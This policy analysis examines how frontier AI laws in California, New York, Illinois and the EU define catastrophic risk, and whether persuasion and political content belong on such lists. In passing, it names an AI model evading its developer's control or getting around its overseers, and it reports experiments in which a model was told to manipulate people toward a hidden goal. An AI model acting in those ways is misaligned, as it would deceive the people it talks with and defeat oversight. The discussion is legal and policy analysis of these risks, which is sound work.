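Critics who think the government was punishing Anthropic point mainly to the circumstances. EFF argues that an administration otherwise hostile to AI regulation repeatedly singled out the one company that had resisted the Pentagon. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, said the priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

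The export order looks more like a hurried reaction to a genuine report than a planned reprisal, although bad relations may have made officials quicker to choose the harshest option. The original report came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success. Within two weeks the White House had also restrained OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. The government lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, and the Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth was pleased with the order, but that does not show that he caused it. The evidence of political control is stronger for the supply-chain designation, which followed directly from Anthropic's refusal and which one court has found to be retaliation.

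### Whether a published threshold would have changed the outcome

A published capability threshold would probably not have settled the Fable 5 dispute. Both sides agreed the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards, so it would have exceeded any sensible threshold for cyber capabilities. They disagreed about how badly the safeguards had failed, and Anthropic says governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on such failures.

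A published standard for scoring safeguard failures might have changed the government's response. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring a failure by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to uplift. If weaker models really could do the same work, the flaw would have scored low, and officials would have had to explain why they were acting anyway. A company whose product is at stake should not write that scale alone. The Atlantic Council wants published criteria, written findings and expiry dates for such orders, but concedes that the restriction might still have happened with them in place.

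OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 fell below the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk that the company had published, but the government still asked for a limited release. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. An official threshold would have given the company firmer grounds for refusing, but a developer that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model may comply even when its current model is below the threshold.

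No capability threshold would have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, because their dispute was over what the company would allow and had little to do with Claude's capability. The June order's clause disclaiming licensing did not help against the Commerce Department either, because the department was acting under a different law. To close that gap, a threshold statute would have to be the only law under which the government may restrict a model's release for safety reasons, though the Pentagon could still choose its own suppliers.

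## Choosing the harms and setting the numbers

A drafter has to define the harm first, because the tests, precautions and penalties all depend on that definition. In the American state laws, it also determines which of a company's statements the state can punish. New York's attorney general may seek up to $1 million the first time a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about "catastrophic risk". If legislators expanded that term to include harm to society, the attorney general could also sue over such statements about the developer's effect on society.

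### One definition in three states, and three alternatives

California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after lawmakers accepted a rewrite based on California's text (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The final wording is in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois bill text uses the same operative words as the California and New York laws (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to theirs.

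All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. A harm is large enough if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
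- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The EU AI Act regulates "systemic risk" instead. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition contains no casualty or damage figure. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state does.

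Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for a federal law in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists four risks and recommends a definition in line with California's. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress build on the state laws and require companies to evaluate "severe" risks, but it never defines "severe". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause.

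| | Casualties and damage | Listed risks | Causal link | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Developer's work will "materially contribute" | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm from other software if the model's part was not material; lost share value (California and New York) |
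| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | No figures | No closed list; broad categories of harm | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | "Significant"; refers to S.B. 53 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research and development | "Materially contribute" | None of its own |
| OpenAI's proposal | No figures | Cyber; CBRN; loss of control; misalignment; progress towards recursive self-improvement | None attached to the listed risks | None attached to the listed risks |

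### What the numbers fix and what they leave open

A casualty figure is hard to reinterpret, whereas an agency can issue guidance on what "serious harm to public order" means. Choosing the figure is still a value judgement, and California's changed during drafting. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of an earlier draft, gives the figure as more than 100 people. By September it was 50, which widened the bill, although most of the other late amendments narrowed it.

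The state laws put a number on how severe a harm must be but describe the required probability only in words. Suppose one model creates a one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 60 people, and another creates a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills ten million. The expected toll is six deaths in the first case and ten in the second. Both harms are severe enough to meet the laws' thresholds, but the laws don't specify how large a chance must be to count as "material".

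For now developers answer that question themselves, because S.B. 53 mostly requires them to publish their own thresholds and explain how they manage the risks. A vague word does limited harm in a disclosure law. If Congress copied the definition into a law that let an agency block a release, officials would decide what "material" meant, which would give them much more power. Anthropic's proposal, which borrows the definition and also sets out options for blocking unsafe models, would need a firmer standard of probability than California's.

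The laws also leave "serious injury" undefined. Because they use the narrower phrase "bodily injury" elsewhere, a regulator could argue that "serious injury" includes psychological harm, which would make the 51-person threshold much easier to reach. Writing "serious bodily injury" would rule out that reading. None of the three definitions adjusts the dollar figure for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would cover smaller harms without legislators voting for the change. Anthropic's proposal adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation, and a drafter could do the same for the damage threshold.

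Numerical thresholds also limit only the duties they are attached to. For example, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, which includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person.

### The words around the numbers

The single-incident rule stops officials from adding up small harms until they reach 50. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be connected with some deaths in any year, just as cars and telephones are. The July draft was looser and referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". But the final wording would also exclude a criminal group that used a model for 30 separate thefts of $40 million each, because no single theft would come near the limit even though the losses would total $1.2 billion. A drafter could cover this by counting a series of attacks by the same people as one incident,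 which would still exclude unconnected harms.

"Materially contribute" is a weaker test than causing the harm. It has to be, because a terrorist who uses a model also needs equipment, materials and intent. But it is stricter than "relevant", the word that American officials stretched to cover nearly everyone's phone records. For weapons, the phrase "expert-level assistance" narrows the test further by excluding help that any textbook could give. In its analysis of the September text, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the California committee traces this approach to the governor's expert working group, which advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what tools such as search engines already create. Marginal risk is close to uplift, which a tester can try to measure.

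A closed list covers only the harms it names. The state laws use the phrase "any of the following" and then list three items. OpenAI's blueprint says the most severe risks "include" its examples, and Anthropic says its obligations "prioritize" its four categories. Those verbs suit a policy paper, but in a statute either one would let a regulator add a risk by interpretation. A legislature that closes its list must be ready to amend it. California's legislature took that approach when deciding which developers to cover. Its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), accept that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and say that "additional legislation may be needed" if they do. A later section covers who should have the power to amend.

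A closed list can also grow if its items depend on other laws. The July draft covered any unsupervised act that would be "a serious or violent felony", a category that expands whenever California lawmakers add a crime to it. The final text names four crimes instead. Their definitions still depend on the criminal code, but legislators are unlikely to change the definition of a crime such as murder to regulate AI.

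Among the exclusions, the one for public information matters most for speech. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already find, in a "substantially similar form", in a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This resembles the exemption for informational materials that helped TikTok in court, but it is narrower because it protects information only if people can already get it elsewhere. The exclusion is hard to apply when a model combines public facts from fifty scattered papers into a working recipe that is not itself public. The California committee plainly meant to regulate that case, because it gives the ability to synthesise such information as a reason for regulating frontier models. A court could read "substantially similar form" either way, so a drafter who shares the committee's view should say that the risk from a new compilation can count.

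The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" keeps a state law out of military and intelligence work. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in a strike that killed 60 people, California could not treat the risk of such a strike as catastrophic. A state would probably struggle to regulate such operations anyway. But a developer may be unable to tell whether a secret operation is lawful, and therefore whether it has to assess the risk. The exclusion also does not cover state or foreign governments.

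The exclusion for lost share value prevents a small incident from counting as a catastrophe because of how investors react. A minor cyberattack by an unsupervised agent might cost a company $5 million to repair but reduce its market value by more than $1 billion when the news came out. Without the exclusion, that attack could pass the damage limit. The exclusion mentions only equity, so people could still argue over whether a fall in the price of government bonds counts as damage.

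### Five invented events

Each definition describes a risk in advance, so the test is whether a developer would have to plan for events of this kind. This section assumes that a covered frontier model plays some part in each event.

| Event | State laws | EU AI Act | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen release kills 60 | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon | Yes | Yes, on the same terms | Listed, but severity undefined |
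| Cyberattack costs $1.2 billion | Only if the model acted unsupervised | Yes | Listed, but depends on how much of S.B. 53 it borrows | Listed, but severity undefined |
| False rumour, then riots that kill 55 | No, unless the model had evaded control | Arguably | No, with the same exception | Not as such |
| 60 separate suicides linked to chatbots | No | Arguably | No | Not as such |
| Leak embarrasses a government | No | Weak, but arguable | No | Only if it involves hacking |

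**The pathogen.** The sixty deaths exceed the limit of 50, though they would have fallen short of the July draft's 100. The result then depends on whether the model gave "expert-level assistance". The public-information exclusion would apply if the attacker had only read the model's summary of a published paper, but the model's help would count if it had spent weeks working out why the attacker's cultures kept dying, even if each piece of advice could be found in a textbook. The threshold also requires a weapon, so it would not cover a vaccine laboratory that used the model and accidentally let the same pathogen escape, even if just as many people died. The EU's "public health" wording covers both the attack and the accident.

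The state laws count a cyberattack only if the AI acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They would cover an attack in which an AI agent chose the targets and broke in by itself, but not one in which a gang directed the model at each step, however much the model helped and however costly the damage. The July draft would have covered the gang's attack as well, because it applied to a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". This is the clearest case of a narrow definition missing a serious danger, and a drafter could fix it by extending the weapons test, expert-level assistance, to cyberattacks. Anthropic's list mentions offensive cyber operations without any condition about supervision, but federal law would include that condition if Congress adopted California's definition whole.

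The $1.2 billion also needs checking. If $300 million of it was a fall in the victim's share price, the remaining $900 million is below the limit. According to the California text on Counsel Stack, the laws count damage to "tangible or intangible" property, so destroyed data probably counts. It is less clear whether profits lost during a shutdown count.

**The rumour.** The riots kill 55 people, perhaps in one night, so neither the number of deaths nor the single-incident rule excludes the event, but the list of acts does. A person who spreads a false rumour does not commit murder merely because a mob later kills someone, so a model that spreads one doesn't either. The law would apply, whatever the model had said, if it had escaped its developer's control and spread the rumour on its own, because evading control is on the list. In the EU, "public security" and "the society as a whole" are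 broad enough to include the riots, and the act's code of practice names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, which the next section discusses.

The sixty suicides exceed the 50-death threshold but don't meet the rule, because they are separate incidents and encouraging suicide is not on the list. Removing the single-incident rule would therefore not be enough to bring them in. A regulator who wanted to act could instead use the reporting duty, which covers a loss of control that causes one death, by arguing that a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's instructions is out of control. A definition of "loss of control" would prevent this expansion by interpretation.

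The EU definition fits these deaths better, because they are a foreseeable effect on public health that could spread at scale. The developer's best answer would be that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, since a much weaker chatbot can also encourage a lonely teenager to attempt suicide.

**The leak** kills nobody and damages no property, so the state laws exclude it. But if an unsupervised agent hacked a ministry and took the documents, it would have carried out an act the laws list, and only the damage threshold would keep the leak outside them. An official might then claim that state secrets are intangible property worth more than $1 billion. Limiting damage to the cost of repair and replacement would block that claim. Under the EU definition, a government could describe the leak as harm to public security, although the definition also protects fundamental rights,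 which include the freedom to publish. OpenAI's blueprint covers risks to "national security and public safety", a phrase governments have often used about embarrassing documents, so Congress would need to define "severe" before adopting the blueprint.

The rumour is the least protected of the three events most likely to tempt officials into content control, because only the closed list excludes it. Adding one item, such as "causing public disorder", would be enough to cover it.

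### Whether the list is too narrow

Critics object that a narrow list neglects the harms AI already causes. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint omits privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and consumer harm. Khan says these harms drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. Khan calls the narrow focus defensible, because it covers the catastrophic harms, but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers to government.

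The neglected harms are well documented. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a health-care tool that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally at-risk white patients, and a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool that disproportionately singled out poor families. It calls the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" by comparison, though potentially catastrophic. On that view, the legislature chose to address possible future dangers instead of harms people had already suffered.

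There is also evidence that developers shaped the laws. Route Fifty reports that S.B. 53 changed significantly at developers' request before New York copied it, and CSIS finds that the state bills that became law mirror existing industry practice. The California committee's September analysis lists concessions to opponents, including dropping mandatory audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Most of these changes weakened the duties or reduced the number of companies covered. The harm list also shrank, most obviously for cyberattacks. But discrimination and privacy were already absent from the July definition, so industry pressure is a better explanation for the law's light duties than for its choice of subject.

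Defenders reply that other laws can deal with the other harms, and this reply has merit. The systems behind the committee's examples of discrimination were mostly small predictive tools. A hiring program that Amazon abandoned in 2015, or a sentencing tool that ProPublica studied in 2016, would fall far below a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier law that covered discrimination would therefore miss most of the systems that have discriminated, while giving officials a reason to examine how a few large chatbots talk about race and sex. Two successive governments could demand opposite changes to the same answers, both citing "bias".

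Many of the other laws already exist. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's act with most state AI laws and proposals, which it describes as concerned with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. ZwillGen (2025) notes bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year. One of them, S.B. 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which addresses the sixty suicides far better than a law about mass-casualty weapons would. The frontier laws do cover some fraud, since they count theft "by false pretense" if a model commits it unsupervised and on a large enough scale.

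The reply fails if the frontier law displaces the other laws. OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan warns that Congress must define that phrase precisely or leave the courts to do it. If a federal law covered only catastrophes but displaced state rules on chatbots and privacy, people would lose protection and get nothing in return. Anthropic's proposal is more careful, since it would displace state law only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. New York's act expressly preserves duties under other laws. That helps victims of fraud and discrimination, but it also leaves other powers that officials might use against a model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. An exclusive threshold statute would close that gap, and it can leave consumer, privacy and civil rights law untouched if it is exclusive only for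 catastrophic risk.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI would both add AI-accelerated research, which the three state laws leave out. OpenAI lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic lists automated research and development "in key domains that could accelerate or amplify" its other three risks. Unlike a biological weapon or a cyberattack, faster research does not itself injure anyone.

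The case for including them is that if models do most of the work of building their successors, a developer might go from a harmless model to a dangerous one between two scheduled tests. Much of this would happen inside the company, before any release that outsiders could examine. The state laws already cover some of it, since they require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But a developer could comply fully with that duty and still progress faster than its assessments could keep up with.

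One argument against listing recursive self-improvement is that nobody can yet say when a developer has crossed the threshold. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure it, and that OpenAI's blueprint leaves a federal agency, CAISI, to develop one later. The word "amplify" also has no natural limit, since faster chips, better textbooks and more biology graduates amplify the other risks too. A legislator who accepts amplifiers on the list will find it hard to explain why persuasive chatbots should stay off it, since propaganda might amplify almost any danger. And because AI research is these companies' main work, an official with authority over it could interfere with nearly any decision a developer makes. The proposed ban on superintelligence, which a later section tests for misuse, raises this problem in an extreme form.

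Automated research works better as a trigger for more frequent testing than as a listed harm. The statute could keep its list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require developers to test for those harms more often once their models can do a stated share of research work unaided. Anthropic proposes something similar for risk reports, which would be due every six months at first but may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates. Each duty would still be tied to a listed harm, and officials could not restrict research merely because it was fast. More frequent testing would not be enough if progress became so rapid that even monthly tests came too late. A legislature worried about that might want a power to pause the research itself, but it should then specify the test result that permits a pause, and nobody can yet do that for recursive self-improvement.

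## Deciding whether persuasion and false information belong on the list

California, New York and Illinois left persuasion off their lists of catastrophic risks, while the EU's code of practice includes it. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that frontier laws should cover only exceptional risks and leave harms such as discrimination and surveillance to other laws. That principle leaves open whether persuasion is an exceptional risk. The case for including it is that a sufficiently persuasive model could swing elections or talk people into disastrous acts. But to regulate that ability, officials have to judge how a model changes people's beliefs, which brings them closer to content control than testing for weapons knowledge would.

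### How developers and the EU have defined the risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. At the "medium" level, a model could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece. At "high" it could match a "country-wide change agent", and at "critical" it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The levels did not depend on whether the message was true, so a model that argued honestly for vaccination would have scored as high as an equally persuasive model that defrauded people.

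OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories on 15 April 2025. Under its new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The most likely are severity and the last criterion, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

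In 2023 OpenAI counted social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, as persuasion. The 2025 version still mentions it, but under long-range autonomy, as a step a model might take toward a cyberattack. Persuasion therefore matters there as a means to another harm.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the new framework. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for research, and that the need for a societal response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The objection is a good argument for continuing to study persuasion, since nobody would want to discover after release that a model had reached the old "critical" level. But it is a weaker argument for legal restrictions at the levels of persuasion seen so far.

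Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold and still marks it "exploratory". This version, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in extra harm "at severe scale". Requiring harm makes the threshold narrower than OpenAI's old scale, but the framework gives no figure for "severe". It also advises against very costly security for such models, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

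The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess. The code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Because the definition lists persuasion separately from deception, it could cover truthful arguments that an official regards as distorting.

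The code led OpenAI to address the category again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with Californian and EU law. The framework defines harmful manipulation through examples such as influence operations and election interference. It sets three capability tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks may be better suited to monitoring after release than to testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

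OpenAI's compliance document also serves as its official framework under S.B. 53, the California law that penalises large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. California's attorney general might argue that the document's promises about manipulation are enforceable, even though legislators left manipulation off the law's narrow list of risks. A court might reject that argument because the statute concerns catastrophic risk. A drafter can prevent the dispute by limiting enforcement to the parts of a framework that deal with listed risks.

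### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model trying to change their minds, and rated it again. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions did so by as much as 27 percent. The most persuasive combination moved participants by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had started out opposed, but it also made more false claims.

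*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) studied national elections. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points.

In its review of earlier work, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both studies the models persuaded people mostly with facts and evidence. It also reports that Hackenburg's team found only small gains from tailoring messages to the individual. Some of the models' factual claims were false, but a good advocate also persuades mainly with information.

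Akbulut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and food supplements. A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in some conversations and not to deceive in others. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about $3.

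On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign petitions, but neither significantly increased donations. Appeals to fear or guilt and six other manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was not. The two versions still did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people about policy.

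The results varied widely by subject and country. On investments, the model with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening existing beliefs than the model without them. On supplements, the model without those instructions was worse at strengthening existing beliefs than the cards. Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

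### Why the results do not support a catastrophic threshold

The DeepMind results leave a regulator without a good measure of manipulative persuasion. A test that counts manipulative techniques does not reliably identify the most persuasive model. A test that counts the people whose minds a model changes would include those it convinced with good evidence. Combining the tests would avoid counting some honest persuasion, but lawful campaigns often use the listed techniques. Charities appeal to guilt, and political campaigners on every side appeal to fear.

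None of the experiments connects a model's persuasiveness to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage either, partly because ethics rules prevent researchers from trying to talk participants into real disasters. Akbulut and her colleagues therefore used small stakes as an indicator of larger ones. Biologists face a similar limit, but they can test whether a novice can grow a harmless organism using the same methods a dangerous one would require. It is much less clear that someone who gives up $3 after a conversation would give up their savings or commit a crime.

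A lost election might lead to a catastrophe, but the danger would depend on how many people the model reached. Suppose a conversation persuades 4 percent of opposing voters to switch sides, which is a generous reading of the American result. In a country with five million opposing voters, a campaign that got 1 percent of them to talk with its chatbot would gain 2,000 votes. If the country's most popular chatbot made the same case to half of them, the campaign would gain 100,000. The model would be equally capable in both cases, so both would fall on the same side of any capability threshold.

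The second case is more worrying. The people best placed to cause it are a chatbot's owner and any government that can pressure the owner, so giving officials authority over what popular chatbots tell people about politics could make the danger worse.

The best argument for a threshold is that these experiments could soon be out of date. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly in single short conversations, whereas people may talk with a chatbot every day for years. If a later model could reliably get ordinary people to hand over their savings or sabotage their workplaces, the gap between changing opinions and causing catastrophes would be much smaller. That possibility justifies more research, and a legislature could add a specific danger to its list once there was evidence of one.

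### Chinese rules that cover politics and weapons together

China regulates chatbots' political content and their safety through the same system. Measures from August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and ban incitement to overthrow the socialist system (Ball and Hackemann, 2026, *Position*). The internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, likewise covers both "cognitive" risks such as fake news and knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

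Companies have built these categories into guardrails, programs that check users' questions and a chatbot's answers and block forbidden ones. The default policy in *SingGuard* (2026), a guardrail from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, includes both weapons of mass destruction and "subversive political advocacy". The second category covers advocacy aimed at "fundamentally changing or overthrowing an existing political system", so it could apply to a peaceful campaign to replace a monarchy with a republic. Another category covers insults to political leaders and "malicious caricature".

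Operators can rewrite SingGuard's rules in ordinary language without retraining it. The developers tested it on content that had been acceptable until they added a new rule. In its slower, more careful mode, SingGuard caught 57 percent of this content, compared with 38 percent for a general-purpose model. It still missed a lot, but an operator can start enforcing a new ban by writing only a few sentences. An operator in another country could also delete the political rules and keep the ones about weapons.

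Other guardrails define the political category differently. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a system using data from the Chinese security company Sangfor, lists "subversion of state power" first among ten harms and terrorism fourth, and explains that the list reflects local content rules. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the category more carefully, covering only deliberate falsehoods that are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or cause social harm. That wording protects honest mistakes and opinions, but its effect depends on who decides what is true, as Russia's wartime rules on "false information" showed. The strictest policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) would ban images that create scepticism about official health advice, though it is a research test, not a law.

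Developers in China must satisfy the same regulator about nerve gas and about the Tiananmen Square massacre. This does not prove that a weapons mandate will grow into censorship, because China's rules covered politics from the start and the state had already censored the internet for decades. But combining the two kinds of rules in one mandate may weaken safety work. If half of the required refusals concern politics, developers have less time for the ones that could prevent mass deaths.

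### The American order against "woke AI"

The United States has no general law on what chatbots may tell people about politics, but the federal government sets conditions on the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these rules and not fixing the problem must pay for the model's removal.

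A government is entitled to accurate software, and the order has some limits. It applies to federal purchases, states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public, and lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model. It also responded to a real failure. In 2024, Google's image generator produced plainly inaccurate pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

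The order is still content control, because it gives companies a financial reason to change which lawful ideas their models express. A company that does not want to maintain separate models for federal and private customers may change the answers everyone receives. The order also names one side's ideas as its example of dogma. The government exerted this control by reusing its purchasing rules in a dispute over ideas.

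The order uses the word "manipulate" for answers influenced by diversity policies. If a safety law listed "harmful manipulation" without a tight definition, an administration that held this view could require safety tests for such answers, and its successor could demand the opposite, as with rules on bias.

### Whether safety methods help censors

Ball and Hackemann, two researchers in Munich, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". The methods used to stop a model explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it discussing a massacre. Developers can filter the text a model learns from, train it to refuse certain questions, or give it hidden instructions and check its answers before users see them. Filtering the training text has the deepest effect but is very expensive. Hidden instructions are cheap and easy to change but have a shallower effect.

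Some of their evidence concerns private owners. Elon Musk's company changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok to reflect his political views, and some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler. Other evidence shows that censorship can spread without anyone ordering it. Western models sometimes give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the state has already censored the available Chinese text.

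Ball and Hackemann consider two reasons their warning might be less urgent. The first is that governments can censor AI without these methods, as China does by banning foreign models. That is true, but a ban is conspicuous and deprives a country of useful technology, whereas training a model to refuse lets the government keep the technology and remove only the answers it dislikes. The second is that courts and constitutions protect people in democracies. They answer that this protection depends on strong courts and on states' ability to check how companies train their models. They also note that the First Amendment may protect a private owner who slants a model.

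The European laws offered as protection include rules against manipulating public opinion. These rules might restrain an owner who secretly slants a chatbot, but they may not protect against an official who wants to censor, because they require an official to decide what counts as manipulation.

Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, because without it criminals and terrorists could misuse models more easily. They recommend independent audits, public tests for censorship and competition between models. A threshold law can support the first two. A law that requires refusals can list the technical subjects they must cover and require developers to tell an independent auditor about any political category an official asked them to add. Auditors could then compare a model's answers to political questions before and after a safety review.

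### Weapons instructions and opinions

A rule that stops a model from giving instructions for making nerve gas restricts speech, but American law treats such instructions differently from opinions. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An essay that defends a past gas attack is therefore usually legal. But it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the learner intends to use it in one. In 1997 a federal appeals court also let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant criminals to use the book.

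A drafter can turn this distinction into a test by removing the opinions from an answer and asking whether the rest would still help someone build the weapon. A political manifesto that includes a synthesis method would fail, but would pass with the method removed. The line is less clear when the technical information is already public. In 1979 the government won an order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after others published similar material. The state laws' exclusion for public information deals with much of this problem.

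False statements are harder to regulate than weapons instructions. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the plurality opinion rejected the idea that falsehood alone removes constitutional protection. The government can still punish fraud and defamation because they cause specific legal harm. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a case. But users have a right to receive information, and developers may have a right to choose what their models express, so a drafter should allow for the possibility that the First Amendment applies.

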